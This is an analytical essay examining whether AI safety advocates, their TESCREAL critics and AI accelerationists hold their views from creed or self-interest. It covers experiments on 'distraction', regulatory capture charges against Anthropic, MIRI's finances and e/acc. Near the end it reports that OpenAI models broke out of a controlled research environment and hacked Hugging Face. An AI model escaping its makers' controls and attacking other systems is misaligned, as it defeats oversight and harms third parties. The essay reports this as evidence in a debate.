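*The TESCREAL Bundle*, from Gebru's research institute DAIR, repeats the argument and quotes Torres on effective altruists and effective accelerationists: "their respective visions of the future are more or less identical." In Truthdig's *‘Effective Accelerationism’ and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia*, Torres argues that many longtermists want to slow down because a badly built AI would ruin this shared utopia as well as kill the people now alive.

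Maréchal (2026), who works in technology policy, updates the case in *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know*, written in September 2026. She points out that SpaceX told investors the industry was close to artificial general intelligence, in a share sale that briefly made Elon Musk a trillionaire. She calls the belief system a cult, an inflammatory label that adds little to the argument. More interestingly, she observes that politicians and journalists outside it now treat it as settled that AI will transform work and world politics and that everyone else can only adapt, while they pass over the beliefs about posthumans that, she says, led to those conclusions. If she is right, a society could absorb an ideology's conclusions without examining its premises, which is close to what Mannheim meant by the total conception.

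In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, an essay in a magazine with ties to effective altruism, Brennan is hostile to this argument but concedes that Yudkowsky and Andreessen share several assumptions. Both believe that human minds are not unique, that the future will get very strange very soon, that AI is among the technologies that matter most, and that intelligences descended from humanity should spread across the stars. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, whose common ground is hard to see until someone has to explain elections to a medieval peasant. The acronym can help newcomers to the AI debate, who are in the peasant's position.

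### Whether the shared beliefs are false

Brennan compares the camps to Republicans and Democrats, who both believe in liberal democracy. That shared belief does not prove that both parties are wrong about tax. To show that the two AI camps share an error, Gebru and Torres would have to identify a shared belief and show that it is wrong.

The view that human minds are not unique is respectable in philosophy, and many people who have never heard of extropianism hold it. The view that minds ought to spread across the stars is a value judgement, which people can reject but can't refute with a measurement. The camps flatly disagree about whether advanced AI is likely to kill people, which matters most for policy. Evidence against Yudkowsky's position on that question would mostly support Andreessen's, and vice versa.

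Torres also shares much with the safety camp. In a passage that Brennan quotes, Torres writes that if technology keeps developing at its current rate, a global catastrophe is "almost certainly a matter of when rather than if". Torres supports a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one. So a person can share the safety advocates' alarm and want AI stopped while rejecting the advocates' vision of paradise.

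Torres also criticises how members of these movements reason, and this part of the charge is stronger. The philosopher Nick Bostrom asks readers to suppose a 1 per cent chance that the future could hold 10⁵² digital lives, which gives an expected 10⁵⁰ lives. Lowering the risk of extinction by a billionth of a billionth of one percentage point, or 10⁻²⁰, would then add 10³⁰ expected lives, compared with a present population of about 8 × 10⁹. Anyone who took this calculation at face value could justify almost any sacrifice of living people for an imperceptible change in the odds. Torres thinks the danger is practical, and cites Yudkowsky's willingness to risk nuclear war to prevent the building of AGI.

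Brennan replies that philosophers in these movements mostly treat such sums as paradoxes to be solved, and that people who worry about AI don't rely on them because they think the danger is large and close. Someone who accepts a 10 per cent chance that AI kills everybody, a figure Evan Hubinger of Anthropic thinks is too low, doesn't need to count future people, since 10 per cent of 8 billion is an expected 800 million deaths. Longtermism would strengthen the case for caution, but the case holds without it if the 10 per cent estimate is right. Judging that estimate requires evidence about the machines and the companies that build them, which the history of transhumanism doesn't provide.

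This reply does not refute Maréchal's complaint that officials treat forecasts about AI as settled fact. If officials adopted the forecasts without asking for the evidence, they formed a belief badly, even if the forecasts come true. But Maréchal would need to show that they didn't ask, and the officials' repeating the forecasts doesn't show that.

### Whom the beliefs serve

The functional charge has some force against the acceleration side, because it is easy to see how belief in imminent superintelligence helps a company that is selling shares. DAIR goes further and says that people in the movement use the language of safety and benefiting humanity to escape accountability. But to meet the standard in the table, a critic would also have to show that the belief is mistaken and that it persists because it is profitable.

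DeepSeek, a laboratory in China, where there are few rationalists or extropians, has also named artificial general intelligence as its goal. Californian ideas may still have influenced it, but its example suggests that rivalry and profit can keep a race going without much influence from cosmism.

The charge that the ideology exists to serve AI companies is hard to square with people on the safety side who want to close the industry down. Nate Soares belongs to the bundle on any reading, yet he signed November's statement against Anthropic alongside Torres. Torres's answer, as Häggström (2024) relays it in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, is that such people will rejoin the race once they think the technical problem of controlling AI has been solved. Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who says his "true heart" is on the safety side, used to find this idea absurd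 but now sees some support for it. The heads of the three leading laboratories signed a 2023 statement on the risk of extinction and went on racing, and until recently talk of slowing AI down was close to taboo among safety researchers, who feared looking like Luddites. This is fair evidence about those executives and about the safety movement as it was, but little evidence of what someone like Soares would do if he thought the control problem had been solved.

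The historian of technology Lee Vinsel suggested another way in which opponents of a technology can help its sellers. In a 2021 essay he coined the word "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts the sellers' claims about what a product can do but treats them as reasons for dread instead of hope. His examples were mostly critics of social media and other technologies, but people soon applied the idea to AI. An investor who hears that a company's next model might end the world may conclude that the model is very capable. The idea also applies to some critics of both camps, because anyone who warns that AI will make most workers superfluous is also accepting a claim made by its sellers.

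Repeating a seller's claim is hype only if the claim is exaggerated, so Vinsel's objection still depends on whether the claim is true. It also assumes that alarming talk attracts money. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, looked for evidence of this and found none. Funding for generative AI rose almost eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, while talk of extinction was also growing. They think the release of ChatGPT is the simpler explanation for both, but they don't prove it, and one of them, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which has an interest in that conclusion. Nobody seems to have measured how a warning affects a company's share price or its next round of funding.

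### An experiment on distraction

The most common functional charge is that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms AI already does. A 2023 *Nature* editorial urged people to stop talking about a future doomsday and concluded, as quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive". This charge depends on concern being a fixed quantity, and Häggström points out that it might not be. If a frightening story about AI makes people more interested in everything that could go wrong with it, researchers on bias and surveillance could benefit.

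Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists in Zurich, tested the assumption on the public in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, and registered their hypotheses in advance. The first experiment had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. One group read five headlines, with opening lines, about AI as a threat to human survival. A second group read about present harms, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. To keep the tone constant, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*. Participants in the first experiment then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. Those in the second rated how likely the outcomes were within ten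 years and how large their impact would be, and those in the third rated all three.

The extinction headlines raised the rating of AI's capability to cause an existential disaster by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. They also raised the capability rating for present harms, by 0.18 points in the first experiment and 0.12 in the third, though the rise in the third could be due to chance once Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests they ran. If fear of extinction crowds out other worries, the ratings of present harms should have dropped.

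One result did point towards distraction. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After the correction, the p-value was 0.051, just above the usual threshold for significance. The third, larger experiment found a rise of 0.11 points instead, well within chance. Its participants also thought present harms more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had seen.

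Hoes doesn't seem to have wanted to help the safety camp. When she announced the paper, she called extinction worries "sci-fi doom". *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post by a writer who takes those worries seriously, says that her bias, if any, was against the safety camp. Wishful thinking is therefore an unlikely explanation for her result.

The experiment is limited because nobody in it had to give anything up. Participants could rate two dangers highly, but a senator with one afternoon for a hearing or a foundation with a fixed budget has to choose between them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes much the same point, treating the result as evidence against distraction in individuals but leaving open what happens to funding, expertise and the attention of regulators. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue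 that influential plans for governing AI can make documented harms harder to see.

There is less evidence on institutions, and most of it comes from people on the safety side. Häggström cites Erich Grunewald, who compared several measures of attention and funding before and after the open letters of spring 2023 and found that AI ethics had gained on balance by the end of that year. Grunewald published this on LessWrong, and the release of GPT-4 that same spring could explain the gain by itself. Swoboda and colleagues point to California, where Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes but vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risk. They accept that some trade-offs exist, since cleaning biased data costs money but does little to prevent an AI takeover. The strong claim that warnings about extinction make the public care less about present harms has failed its best test so far, but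 the weaker claim that they divert budgets and hearings from those harms might still be true.

### Shared ancestors

The history is the best-documented part of Gebru and Torres's case. The biologist Julian Huxley, an early transhumanist, was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962. Bostrom and Yudkowsky both took part in the extropian movement before they became known for writing about AI. Critics of the TESCREAL acronym mostly dispute how widely it applies. Torres counts anyone with links to more than one of the seven movements as a TESCREAList, a standard that is easy to meet in a city where people in these movements socialize with each other. Oliver Habryka of LessWrong says that he has never met a cosmist, although the label implies that he is close to them.

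Even if the family tree is entirely correct, transhumanism's eugenic ancestry doesn't help in judging whether engineers can control a superhuman machine. Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics", also worked out the idea of correlation, and his follower Karl Pearson gave it the formula that researchers still use, including to measure racial bias in algorithms. Nobody thinks the formula is wrong because of what Pearson wanted it for, but its ancestry is a reason to look closely at how people have used it. Similarly, eugenic ancestry is a good reason to check whether transhumanists rank human lives by intelligence, and Torres quotes Bostrom worrying that less intelligent people have more children.

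A belief's pedigree is also the wrong kind of evidence for a fault of origin as Cabezas describes it, which depends on why people living now took up the belief and whether vanity or position played a part. Torres does offer an explanation of that kind, arguing that atheists who missed the comforts of religion built a new one with a heaven, a god and a demon. The best evidence for this is how some members talk about themselves. Luke Muehlhauser, who used to work with Yudkowsky, wrote that the world must be saved by "mathematicians, computer scientists, and philosophers", which gives people in those fields a flattering reason to agree. But nobody has tested whether people would have dropped the belief if it had flattered them less. The religious explanation is also harder to apply to everyone who worries about AI, since Geoffrey Hinton came to the worry through a career building neural networks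 and had enough prestige without it.

Resemblance to religion is even weaker evidence. An essay for the Social Science Research Council compares AI warnings to older prophecies of apocalypse and concludes that the warnings should matter less to policy and more as a sign of "repressed ancient anxieties". A warning about an incoming asteroid would resemble the same prophecies, so by the same reasoning we could dismiss it without checking whether the asteroid was real.

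### The critics' own motives

Mannheim's problem implies that critics of both camps can also hold beliefs that serve their own interests. Gebru's institute studies the harms that, according to the distraction charge, the public neglects, so it stands to gain money and attention if people accept the charge. Torres used to be a longtermist and now campaigns against longtermism, and people who leave a movement can be as invested in its being wrong as members are in defending it. Kumar and colleagues observed that academics and artists have their livelihoods at stake.

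Häggström offers three guesses about why AI ethicists dismiss extinction. One is that speakers who open every talk with a joke about the Terminator come to believe the joke. Another is that people used to seeing society as a conflict between privileged and marginalised groups struggle to make sense of a danger that would kill both. The third partly blames his own side. Safety advocates often talked about people thousands of years in the future instead of saying that everyone alive is in danger, which may have made the matter sound less urgent. He admits that these guesses are the most speculative part of his essay. They also depend on a shaky inference, that because the ethicists' arguments seem so weak to him, something else must explain their view. Huang reasoned in the same way when he couldn't make sense of people who build AI and fear it. An ethicist who finds Häggström's arguments weak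 could make the same inference about him.

Häggström's better evidence is a quotation. Hinton told *Rolling Stone* that he saw digital intelligence replacing humanity as a more serious threat than bias and discrimination, but added that those problems "are happening now and need to be confronted urgently". According to Häggström, Gebru and Torres left out the final clause when they quoted this sentence in their 2024 paper on TESCREAL, which made Hinton sound as though he didn't care. Häggström calls the cut malicious. It could have been careless, and one quotation isn't enough to tell which, but anyone can check it against the original, and the missing words were the ones that counted against their argument.

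The distraction charge itself looks a little like an ideology in the critical sense. A group shares it, the group would benefit if others believed it, and the results of the best experiment count against its simple form. But nobody has shown that the critics hold it because of the benefit. They may have seen extinction fill the front pages in 2023 and drawn the natural conclusion.

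## The argument that AI safety is driven by creed or self-interest

Acceleration advocates, who seldom argue in Mannheim's terms, say that chief executives warn of catastrophe to get laws that hurt their competitors, that researchers warn of it because donors pay them to, and that many of the rest have joined something like a doomsday cult. *Why AI Will Save the World* (Andreessen, 2023) makes all of these charges, and later critics have mostly repeated them with names and dates added.

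### Baptists and bootleggers

Andreessen took his best-known argument from the economist Bruce Yandle. In 1976 Yandle joined a federal council that reviewed proposed regulations. He believed that regulators wrote wasteful rules because they didn't understand economics, but many of them turned out to understand it quite well, he recalled in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983). The companies surprised him more, because some were afraid he would succeed in abolishing costly rules. He came to think that businesses often want regulation because it protects them from competition.

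Yandle's example was the laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists campaign for these laws because they disapprove of drinking. Bootleggers support them because on Sundays nobody else can sell a drink. Yandle also mentioned the weavers of thirteenth-century London, who got a clause into Magna Carta requiring all cloth in the kingdom to match the London standard.

Andreessen sets the story in Prohibition and then applies it to AI. His Baptists sincerely believe that AI threatens humanity: "strap them to a polygraph, they really mean it". His bootleggers are chief executives who would make more money if the government approved a few AI companies and shut out start-ups and open-source developers, who publish their software for anyone to use. He says that the bootleggers usually win. Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act after the 2008 financial crisis to deal with banks that were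 "too big to fail", and he points out that those banks are now much larger. The banks might have grown without the law, however. Yandle was less fatalistic than Andreessen. He ended his article by observing that Baptists and bootleggers had been agitating for perhaps a century, yet saloons were still there, and usually open on Sundays. In *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999), he called his own theory "crude".

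Yandle's theory explains how laws get passed and why they last. It doesn't imply that the Baptists are wrong about drink. Andreessen accepts this, since he says bootleggers use the Baptists as cover "even when the Baptists are right".

### The charge against Anthropic

In October 2025 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, published an essay saying he was "deeply afraid" of where AI was heading (Lee, 2025, *Anthropic's AI Principles Make It a White House Target*). David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, responded that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means regulation shaped to serve the firms it regulates. He also said the company was mainly responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was damaging start-ups (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Clark called the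 attack "perplexing" and said that Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas (The Decoder, *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*).

Sacks repeated the charge in August 2026. *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’* (Kahn, 2026) reports that he compared an AI regulator to the DMV, the office where Americans queue for driving licences, and predicted long waits while officials tested each model. The Dossier, the newsletter hostile to safety advocates, predicts that compliance costs would keep smaller companies out of the market, and reports that Vice President JD Vance called the big companies' requests for regulation a possible "Trojan horse".

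The economics behind the charge of self-interest are sound, because many of the costs of complying with a safety law are about the same for a large company as for a small one. Suppose, for illustration, that testing and paperwork cost $10 million a year. Anthropic, whose revenue was running at about $7 billion a year in October 2025, would pay 0.14 per cent of it. A start-up with revenue of $100 million would pay 10 per cent. Delays also hurt newcomers more, because an established company can keep selling its current model while officials test the next one. Anthropic could sincerely fear AI and still profit from such a law.

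In California, Anthropic backed SB 53, a bill that requires the largest developers to publish their safety protocols. Like the London weavers, Anthropic wanted the law to require what it was already doing. When it endorsed the bill, it said that the requirements would "formalize practices" that it and other leading laboratories already followed.

Amodei's main reply, in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (2025), is that SB 53 exempts any company with annual revenue below $500 million. He says that Anthropic supported this exemption and proposed an early version of it. The start-up in the example would therefore pay nothing. He also argues that Anthropic has no reason to harm start-ups, because they are among its most important customers. This argument is weaker, because Anthropic might want more start-ups that build apps on its model and fewer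 that compete with it by training their own.

Kahn defends regulation more generally. He quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's quip that a San Francisco sandwich shop faces more regulation than OpenAI or Anthropic, and notes that the city still has more than 3,000 restaurants. He concedes that big chains probably find the rules easier to follow. The comparison is limited, because restaurants are much cheaper to start than AI laboratories. But a company that can afford to train a leading model can probably afford the cost of compliance, and the price of computing power may keep out more competitors than any safety law.

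### What regulatory capture would predict

Regulatory capture is the only charge against safety advocates that yields a testable prediction as its proponents state it. If Anthropic is using fear to capture regulation, it should support rules that burden its competitors more than itself, oppose or weaken rules that do the reverse, and resist exemptions for smaller companies. Amodei publicly claimed the opposite in his August reply to Sacks and others, saying that Anthropic tries "very hard" to propose rules that slow the leading companies and give smaller ones an advantage. A researcher could test both predictions by collecting the bills Anthropic has supported and opposed, along with the amendments it requested, and estimating which companies would bear the cost of each.

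The exemption in SB 53 is evidence against Sacks's argument. But it doesn't show that Anthropic sacrificed much, since the company was already doing most of what the law required.

Anthropic's position on an earlier California bill, SB 1047, is harder to interpret. Campus Technology's *Anthropic Announces Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024) reports that Anthropic helped influence revisions to the bill and then gave it qualified support. Amodei told Governor Gavin Newsom that its benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but that he wasn't certain. He later said he had worried that precise tests would be too rigid and quickly go out of date, according to KQED's *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt*. A company trying to shut out competitors might have welcomed rigid and expensive tests, but a company that simply wanted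 less regulation of itself would also have objected to them.

Amodei also told KQED that Anthropic did not want to stifle competition "or even just be accused of stifling competition". Concern about that accusation may have influenced which bills the company supported in public, so its private requests to legislators would be better evidence of its motives than its endorsements.

Amodei's September 2026 proposals to slow down the most advanced AI are a harder test of the companies' motives than SB 53. An exemption for small companies does little for a challenger trying to catch up with the leaders, because the challenger would lose it by growing. The Dossier accuses the companies that raced ahead of wanting to "pull the ladder up behind them". If that is their aim, they should favour limits that preserve their lead, such as a ban on training any model more powerful than the best one already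 on sale. If they mainly want to reduce the danger, they should accept limits that bind them first, even if competitors catch up.

Anthropic's position on China is mixed evidence for the self-interest argument. Amodei opposes selling American chips to Chinese data centres, and blocking those sales would hold back some of his competitors. But he also says his company has given up significant revenue by refusing to sell its services to Chinese-controlled firms.

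### Salaries that depend on alarm

Andreessen says that people paid to spread panic about AI, including staff at universities, think tanks and activist groups, are probably bootleggers too. This stretches Yandle's theory, in which a bootlegger profits from the law itself. The people Andreessen describes are paid to warn about AI, much as a Baptist minister is paid partly to preach against drink, and the minister's salary doesn't make him a bootlegger.

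METR, a non-profit that tests what AI models can do, fits the theory better, because a law requiring outside tests would increase demand for its work. But ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research* puts its 2024 revenue at $13.6 million, nearly all of it from contributions.

The worry about salaries doesn't depend on Yandle's argument. Suppose a charity raises money by telling donors that AI may kill everyone. If its researchers decided that the risk was tiny, they would have to tell the donors, and might lose their jobs. Some of them have spent twenty years on a subject that few other employers will pay for. They could keep the money coming without lying, by checking reassuring evidence more carefully than alarming evidence.

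Andreessen's passage links to the tax filings of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares work. Critics often say that MIRI pays Yudkowsky $600,000 a year and Soares $235,000, and the filings support them. ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc* gives their 2024 pay as $599,970 and $236,614, not counting benefits. Yudkowsky's salary was much lower when he became famous for his warnings.

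| Year | Contributions to MIRI | MIRI's spending | Yudkowsky's pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | $4.5 million | $6.1 million | $147,697 |
| 2020 | $7.6 million | $7.7 million | $149,829 |
| 2021 | $25.8 million | $6.8 million | $166,490 |
| 2022 | $1.6 million | $5.3 million | $188,233 |
| 2023 | $1.2 million | $6.9 million | $573,477 |
| 2024 | $0.6 million | $6.5 million | $599,970 |

His pay tripled in 2023, the year fear of AI became front-page news. The increase can't explain how he came to expect humanity to lose, since he had announced that view in April 2022, but the money could make him less willing to change his mind.

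Donations to MIRI fell as its message became bleaker, which counts against the charge that alarm brings in money. Donors gave 92 per cent less in 2024 than in 2020, and the 2024 total was slightly less than Yudkowsky's salary. But MIRI may not have been asking for much, since gifts in 2021 had left it with large savings. MIRI's *Form 990* (2025), its tax return for 2024, shows that it spent $5.0 million more than it took in and had $15.2 million left. At that rate its savings would last about three years, after which it would need donors again and would face the pressure that critics describe.

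Less pessimistic groups have raised more money. The Center for AI Safety, for example, had 2024 revenue of $10.2 million and paid its executive director about $321,000, according to Lucido Data's *Center for AI Safety Inc*. Donors evidently don't give in proportion to a group's pessimism, although these groups do different kinds of work and one year's figures can't show much about donors' reasons.

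Safety advocates reply that the worry predates the money in AI safety. The mathematician Norbert Wiener warned in 1960 that machines might pursue goals their makers hadn't intended, and the statistician I. J. Good wrote about the problem of controlling an "ultraintelligent machine" in 1965. Neither had a career in AI safety to protect. Andreessen himself links to an article that calls Wiener the original AI doomer, as evidence that panics about AI are nothing new. Yudkowsky's history is also evidence against the charge. By his account, MIRI's main backer was paying him to build smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible when he told the backer, in 2001, that it might be dangerous. That is some reason to think he formed the belief honestly, but people can later have too much at stake to give up a belief they formed that way.

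They also reply that they could earn more by building AI. Evan Hubinger, for example, earned about $150,000 a year at MIRI before he joined Anthropic, and Soares was a software engineer at Google before he joined MIRI. At $600,000 a year, Yudkowsky would need 167 years to earn the $100 million that hundreds of Anthropic employees each reportedly made from the company's share sale. This is a good reply for people with skills that AI companies want. It's less clear that a company would pay Yudkowsky so well, since he is known for his writing and not for training models. The reply also doesn't apply to executives such as Amodei, who earn their money from AI while warning about it.

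The livelihood charge is hard to test as critics usually put it. It predicts that MIRI will keep warning about AI, but MIRI would also do so if its warnings were correct. A better test would compare how quickly groups with several years of savings and groups that depend on next year's donations lower their risk estimates when reassuring evidence appears.

### Importance, belonging and the end of the world

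People can also benefit from a belief in ways that aren't financial. A bored programmer who becomes convinced that AI will kill everyone gains what feels like the most important job in history, an urgent purpose, and a group of friends who agree with him. If he changed his mind, he would lose that purpose and possibly the friends.

Andreessen describes several of these attractions. He quotes John von Neumann on Robert Oppenheimer's remorse over the atomic bomb: "Some people confess guilt to claim credit for the sin." Andreessen thinks this explains why people who build AI warn about it but keep building it, since the warnings let them boast of its importance without seeming to. He calls the wider movement a cult and compares it to millenarian groups, which expect a catastrophe to transform society. The Dossier makes a similar argument about power, granting that most of the people it calls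 doomers are sincere but saying that they consider themselves the only responsible stewards of the technology.

Safety advocates reply that many of them love technology and would much rather be wrong. Yudkowsky came out of the extropian movement, and MIRI still lists among its charitable purposes building a smarter-than-human intelligence "with humane, stable goals", if that becomes necessary. If people like this believed whatever they wanted to, we would expect them to agree with Andreessen. This is a good answer to the charge that they want the world to end, but they may also want AI to be the most important thing that ever happens, a wish that either paradise or extinction would satisfy.

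The comparison to a millenarian cult is somewhat strained, because the believers in the definition that Andreessen quotes from Wikipedia survive the disaster and enjoy a purified world, while Yudkowsky forecasts that everyone will die. Andreessen addresses this mismatch by suggesting that the believers' reward might come after governments ban AI, when people would at least acknowledge that the believers had been "correct all along".

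A bigger problem is that Andreessen's explanations cover everybody. If a person is paid to worry about AI, he can attribute her worry to the money. If she helped build AI, he can say she is claiming credit, and if she did neither, he can say she has joined the cult. He doesn't describe anyone whose background would count as evidence that the arguments caused the worry. Each explanation may be true of some people, but without a way to tell which ones, it gives no reason to discount what any particular person says.

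Andreessen concedes that he has to answer people's arguments as well as impugn their motives. The writer Alan Jacobs, who sees no plausible way for AI to kill everyone, complains in notes on the essay that Andreessen never does this and just calls people names. That is a little unfair, because Andreessen does argue that AI is a machine with no goals of its own, and is no more likely to come alive than a toaster. Kahn reports that in July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a controlled research environment and hacked another AI company, Hugging Face. The incident shows that a machine can get past its makers' controls and do harm without being alive, though it doesn't show that AI will kill everyone. This is a problem for Andreessen's argument whatever the motives of the people who point it out.

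## The argument that AI acceleration is driven by creed or self-interest

Andreessen attributes his opponents' beliefs to their salaries and their need to belong to something, and his critics make much the same argument about him. They say that he and his allies treat technological progress as sacred and own large stakes in the companies that would profit from it. Some of them separately argue that AI companies that admit the danger have talked themselves into building the technology anyway.

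Creed and self-interest are hard to tell apart here because both are reasons to build AI quickly, so an investment alone doesn't show which one motivated the investor. In Maréchal's account, people who expect superintelligence to solve all of humanity's problems conclude that building it fast is a moral imperative, "not to mention the investment opportunity of a lifetime".

### A list of beliefs

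The best evidence for the charge that creed drives AI acceleration is *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (Andreessen, 2023), which Andreessen posted on his firm's website four months after *Why AI Will Save the World*. It contains about 108 separate statements, according to the *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* page on Kris Yotam's wiki, and many begin with "We believe". Andreessen says he is "here to bring the good news". Instead of citations, he lists 56 "Patron Saints", including John Galt, a character in an Ayn Rand novel. He promises that anyone who reads their work will become a techno-optimist too.

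The religious vocabulary proves little. A bigger problem is that believers can explain away any bad news about some of their beliefs. Andreessen writes that technology can solve every material problem, including those that technology created. If an AI system crippled a hospital, a believer could conclude that hospitals need better AI, and no amount of harm would count against the belief. He also writes that in a "properly free market", comparative advantage, the economist David Ricardo's idea that even people who are best at everything gain by trading with others, "guarantees high employment regardless of the level of technology". No actual market is properly free, so a believer can blame any unemployment on the government.

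Andreessen says that his enemies are bad ideas, not bad people. He describes a six-decade "mass demoralization campaign" and lists names it has gone by, first "existential risk", then "sustainability", "tech ethics" and others. He then attributes "ressentiment", a mix of resentment, bitterness and rage, to the people who hold these ideas. That explains why they might be wrong, but it doesn't show that they are. When Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who had interviewed him earlier that year, published counterarguments, Andreessen permanently blocked him on Twitter. He may have done so out of dogmatism, or because he was busy and annoyed.

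In Andreessen's defence, manifestos usually list beliefs without footnotes. The statement on extinction that the heads of the leading laboratories signed in 2023 was a single sentence and gave no argument either. Andreessen also endorses "testing ideas empirically", and some of his claims are easy to test, such as the claim that Americans emit less carbon per person than they did a century ago. He also doesn't think progress is assured. In *How social media is saving the AI revolution*, Pethokoukis recalls asking him in November 2023 why he was confident that the next 50 years would go better than the last. Andreessen replied that there would probably be another 50 years of relative stagnation. He would have been unlikely to say this if he only wanted to promote his investments, although the answer does let him blame disappointing progress on his enemies.

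The essay still matters to the firm, which on 1 January 2026 reposted the podcast episode in which Horowitz and Andreessen (2023) discuss it. In April 2026, Andreessen called stories of AI job losses "all fake" and predicted a "massive jobs boom", according to Common Dreams' *Big Tech GOP Donor Marc Andreessen Claims AI Better Than Human Workers*. He would need to add a date and a number to make this forecast testable. If the boom then failed to arrive, those who make the charge of creed would expect him to say that governments had prevented it. If he said that he had been wrong, the charge would look much weaker.

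### From Nick Land to Beff Jezos

Andreessen took his central image, the "techno-capital machine", from the British philosopher Nick Land, who hoped for something very different from it. In 1993 Land described capitalism as "an invasion from the future" by artificial intelligence, according to Kritik Bakış's *Silicon Valley’s Favorite Doomsaying Philosopher*. On this view, markets drive people to build the machines that will replace them, and Land did not think anyone should stop it. The idea, which others came to call accelerationism, also provides an excuse for ignoring critics. In *A Quick-and-Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism*, Land lists "you'll be too slow to deal with it coherently" among its predictions.

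Leftists later borrowed the idea for a socialist future in which machines do the work, and neo-Nazis used it to justify terrorism meant to bring society down. According to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*, a pseudonymous Twitter user called Beff Jezos announced effective accelerationism in May 2022 and described it as a product of the "tech Twitter schizosphere". Forbes revealed the following year that he was Guillaume Verdon, a Canadian physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google.

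In *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, Verdon, writing as Beff Jezos, starts from the physicist Jeremy England's work on how matter rearranges itself to draw energy from its surroundings. Verdon infers that the universe favours whatever captures more free energy (energy that can do useful work) and turns it into entropy (roughly, disorder). Living things do this, intelligent ones do it better, and he regards capitalism as a form of intelligence that does it on the scale of a civilization. He concludes that people should speed up this process rather than try to control it from above. He writes of "having faith" in the process and of following the "will of the universe".

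Even if the physics is right, the conclusion doesn't follow. A forest fire turns free energy into entropy much faster than the forest did, but that isn't a reason to start one. A reader commenting on Verdon's post made a similar objection, imagining a doctor who won't treat a woman's cancer because the universe wills that her body should nourish younger living things.

The physics also doesn't guarantee that the favoured future will include people. Verdon writes that the movement has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate", and he expects intelligence to move into machines in order to reach the stars. He doesn't want people to die, and he argues that conscious machines would outcompete unconscious ones. But someone who would welcome machines as humanity's successors will count fewer futures as disasters, so he and a safety advocate may give different probabilities of doom partly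 because they define doom differently.

Andreessen's hopes are nearly the reverse of Land's. He says that the machine "works for us" and looks forward to a population of 50 billion people or more. Lê, in *The No-Human Future*, says that the techno-optimists and the terrorists both misunderstand accelerationism. So Andreessen inherited only a phrase and a liking for speed from Land. Verdon is closer to Land, whom he credits in a note with emphasising that capitalism is a form of intelligence. Land's gloom doesn't show whether AI is dangerous, and neither does the fact that some of the transhumanists' intellectual ancestors were eugenicists.

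Sympathisers see e/acc more as a change of mood than a doctrine. The New Atlantis calls accelerationism "an overdue corrective to years of doom and gloom", and the investor Joe Lonsdale says that Verdon started e/acc as a "cultural counterforce" to people who sow distrust of technology. Much of it was also a joke, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, joined in by posting "You cannot out-accelerate me". Many people who put "e/acc" in their profiles have probably never thought about entropy. The charge of creed fits Verdon's notes well but not Jensen Huang's argument about Huawei, which doesn't appeal to the will of the universe.

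Even Verdon's actions are hard to predict from his creed. In November he signed the statement accusing Anthropic of racing towards self-improving AI. That is odd for a man with faith in the process, unless he objects to a few companies controlling it. That objection would fit his notes, in which he warns at length against control from above.

### Old panics and the cost of delay

Acceleration advocates reply that their confidence comes from history. Andreessen's main example is nuclear power. In 1973 President Nixon called for 1,000 nuclear plants by 2000, and Americans never built most of them. Pethokoukis blames journalists, Hollywood, environmental activists and left-wing politicians for this, and sees a similar coalition forming against AI and data centres. By most estimates, coal kills hundreds of times as many people as nuclear power per unit of electricity. If fear of reactors kept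 coal plants running, it led to many deaths, even though the people who spread it thought they were being careful.

This is a strong example, but it is only one. In 1960 Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the American drug regulator, held up a sedative called thalidomide because she wanted better evidence that it was safe. The drug caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies, mostly in countries that had approved it. People tend to remember a fear as a panic only if it came to nothing, so a collection of past panics will always make fear look foolish. Pessimists Archive, which Andreessen names as a patron saint, is such a collection. A fair test would take fears from some past decade, chosen without regard to how they turned out, and count how many came true.

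Andreessen also claims that the precautionary principle, the rule that people should hold back a technology until they have reason to think it safe, was invented to stop civilian nuclear power. Historians usually trace it instead to West German environmental law in the 1970s, where air pollution was a central concern.

Andreessen's argument is stronger when he says that delaying AI does harm. If AI would have produced a cure in 2030 and a slowdown delays it until 2032, people will die in between whom the cure could have saved. The number depends on how much medicine needs the most powerful models, which a later section examines. He goes further and calls such deaths "a form of murder". In response, Fortune (2023) asked whether anyone seriously wants to slow AI in science and medicine, and what Andreessen makes of the lives that AI could end.

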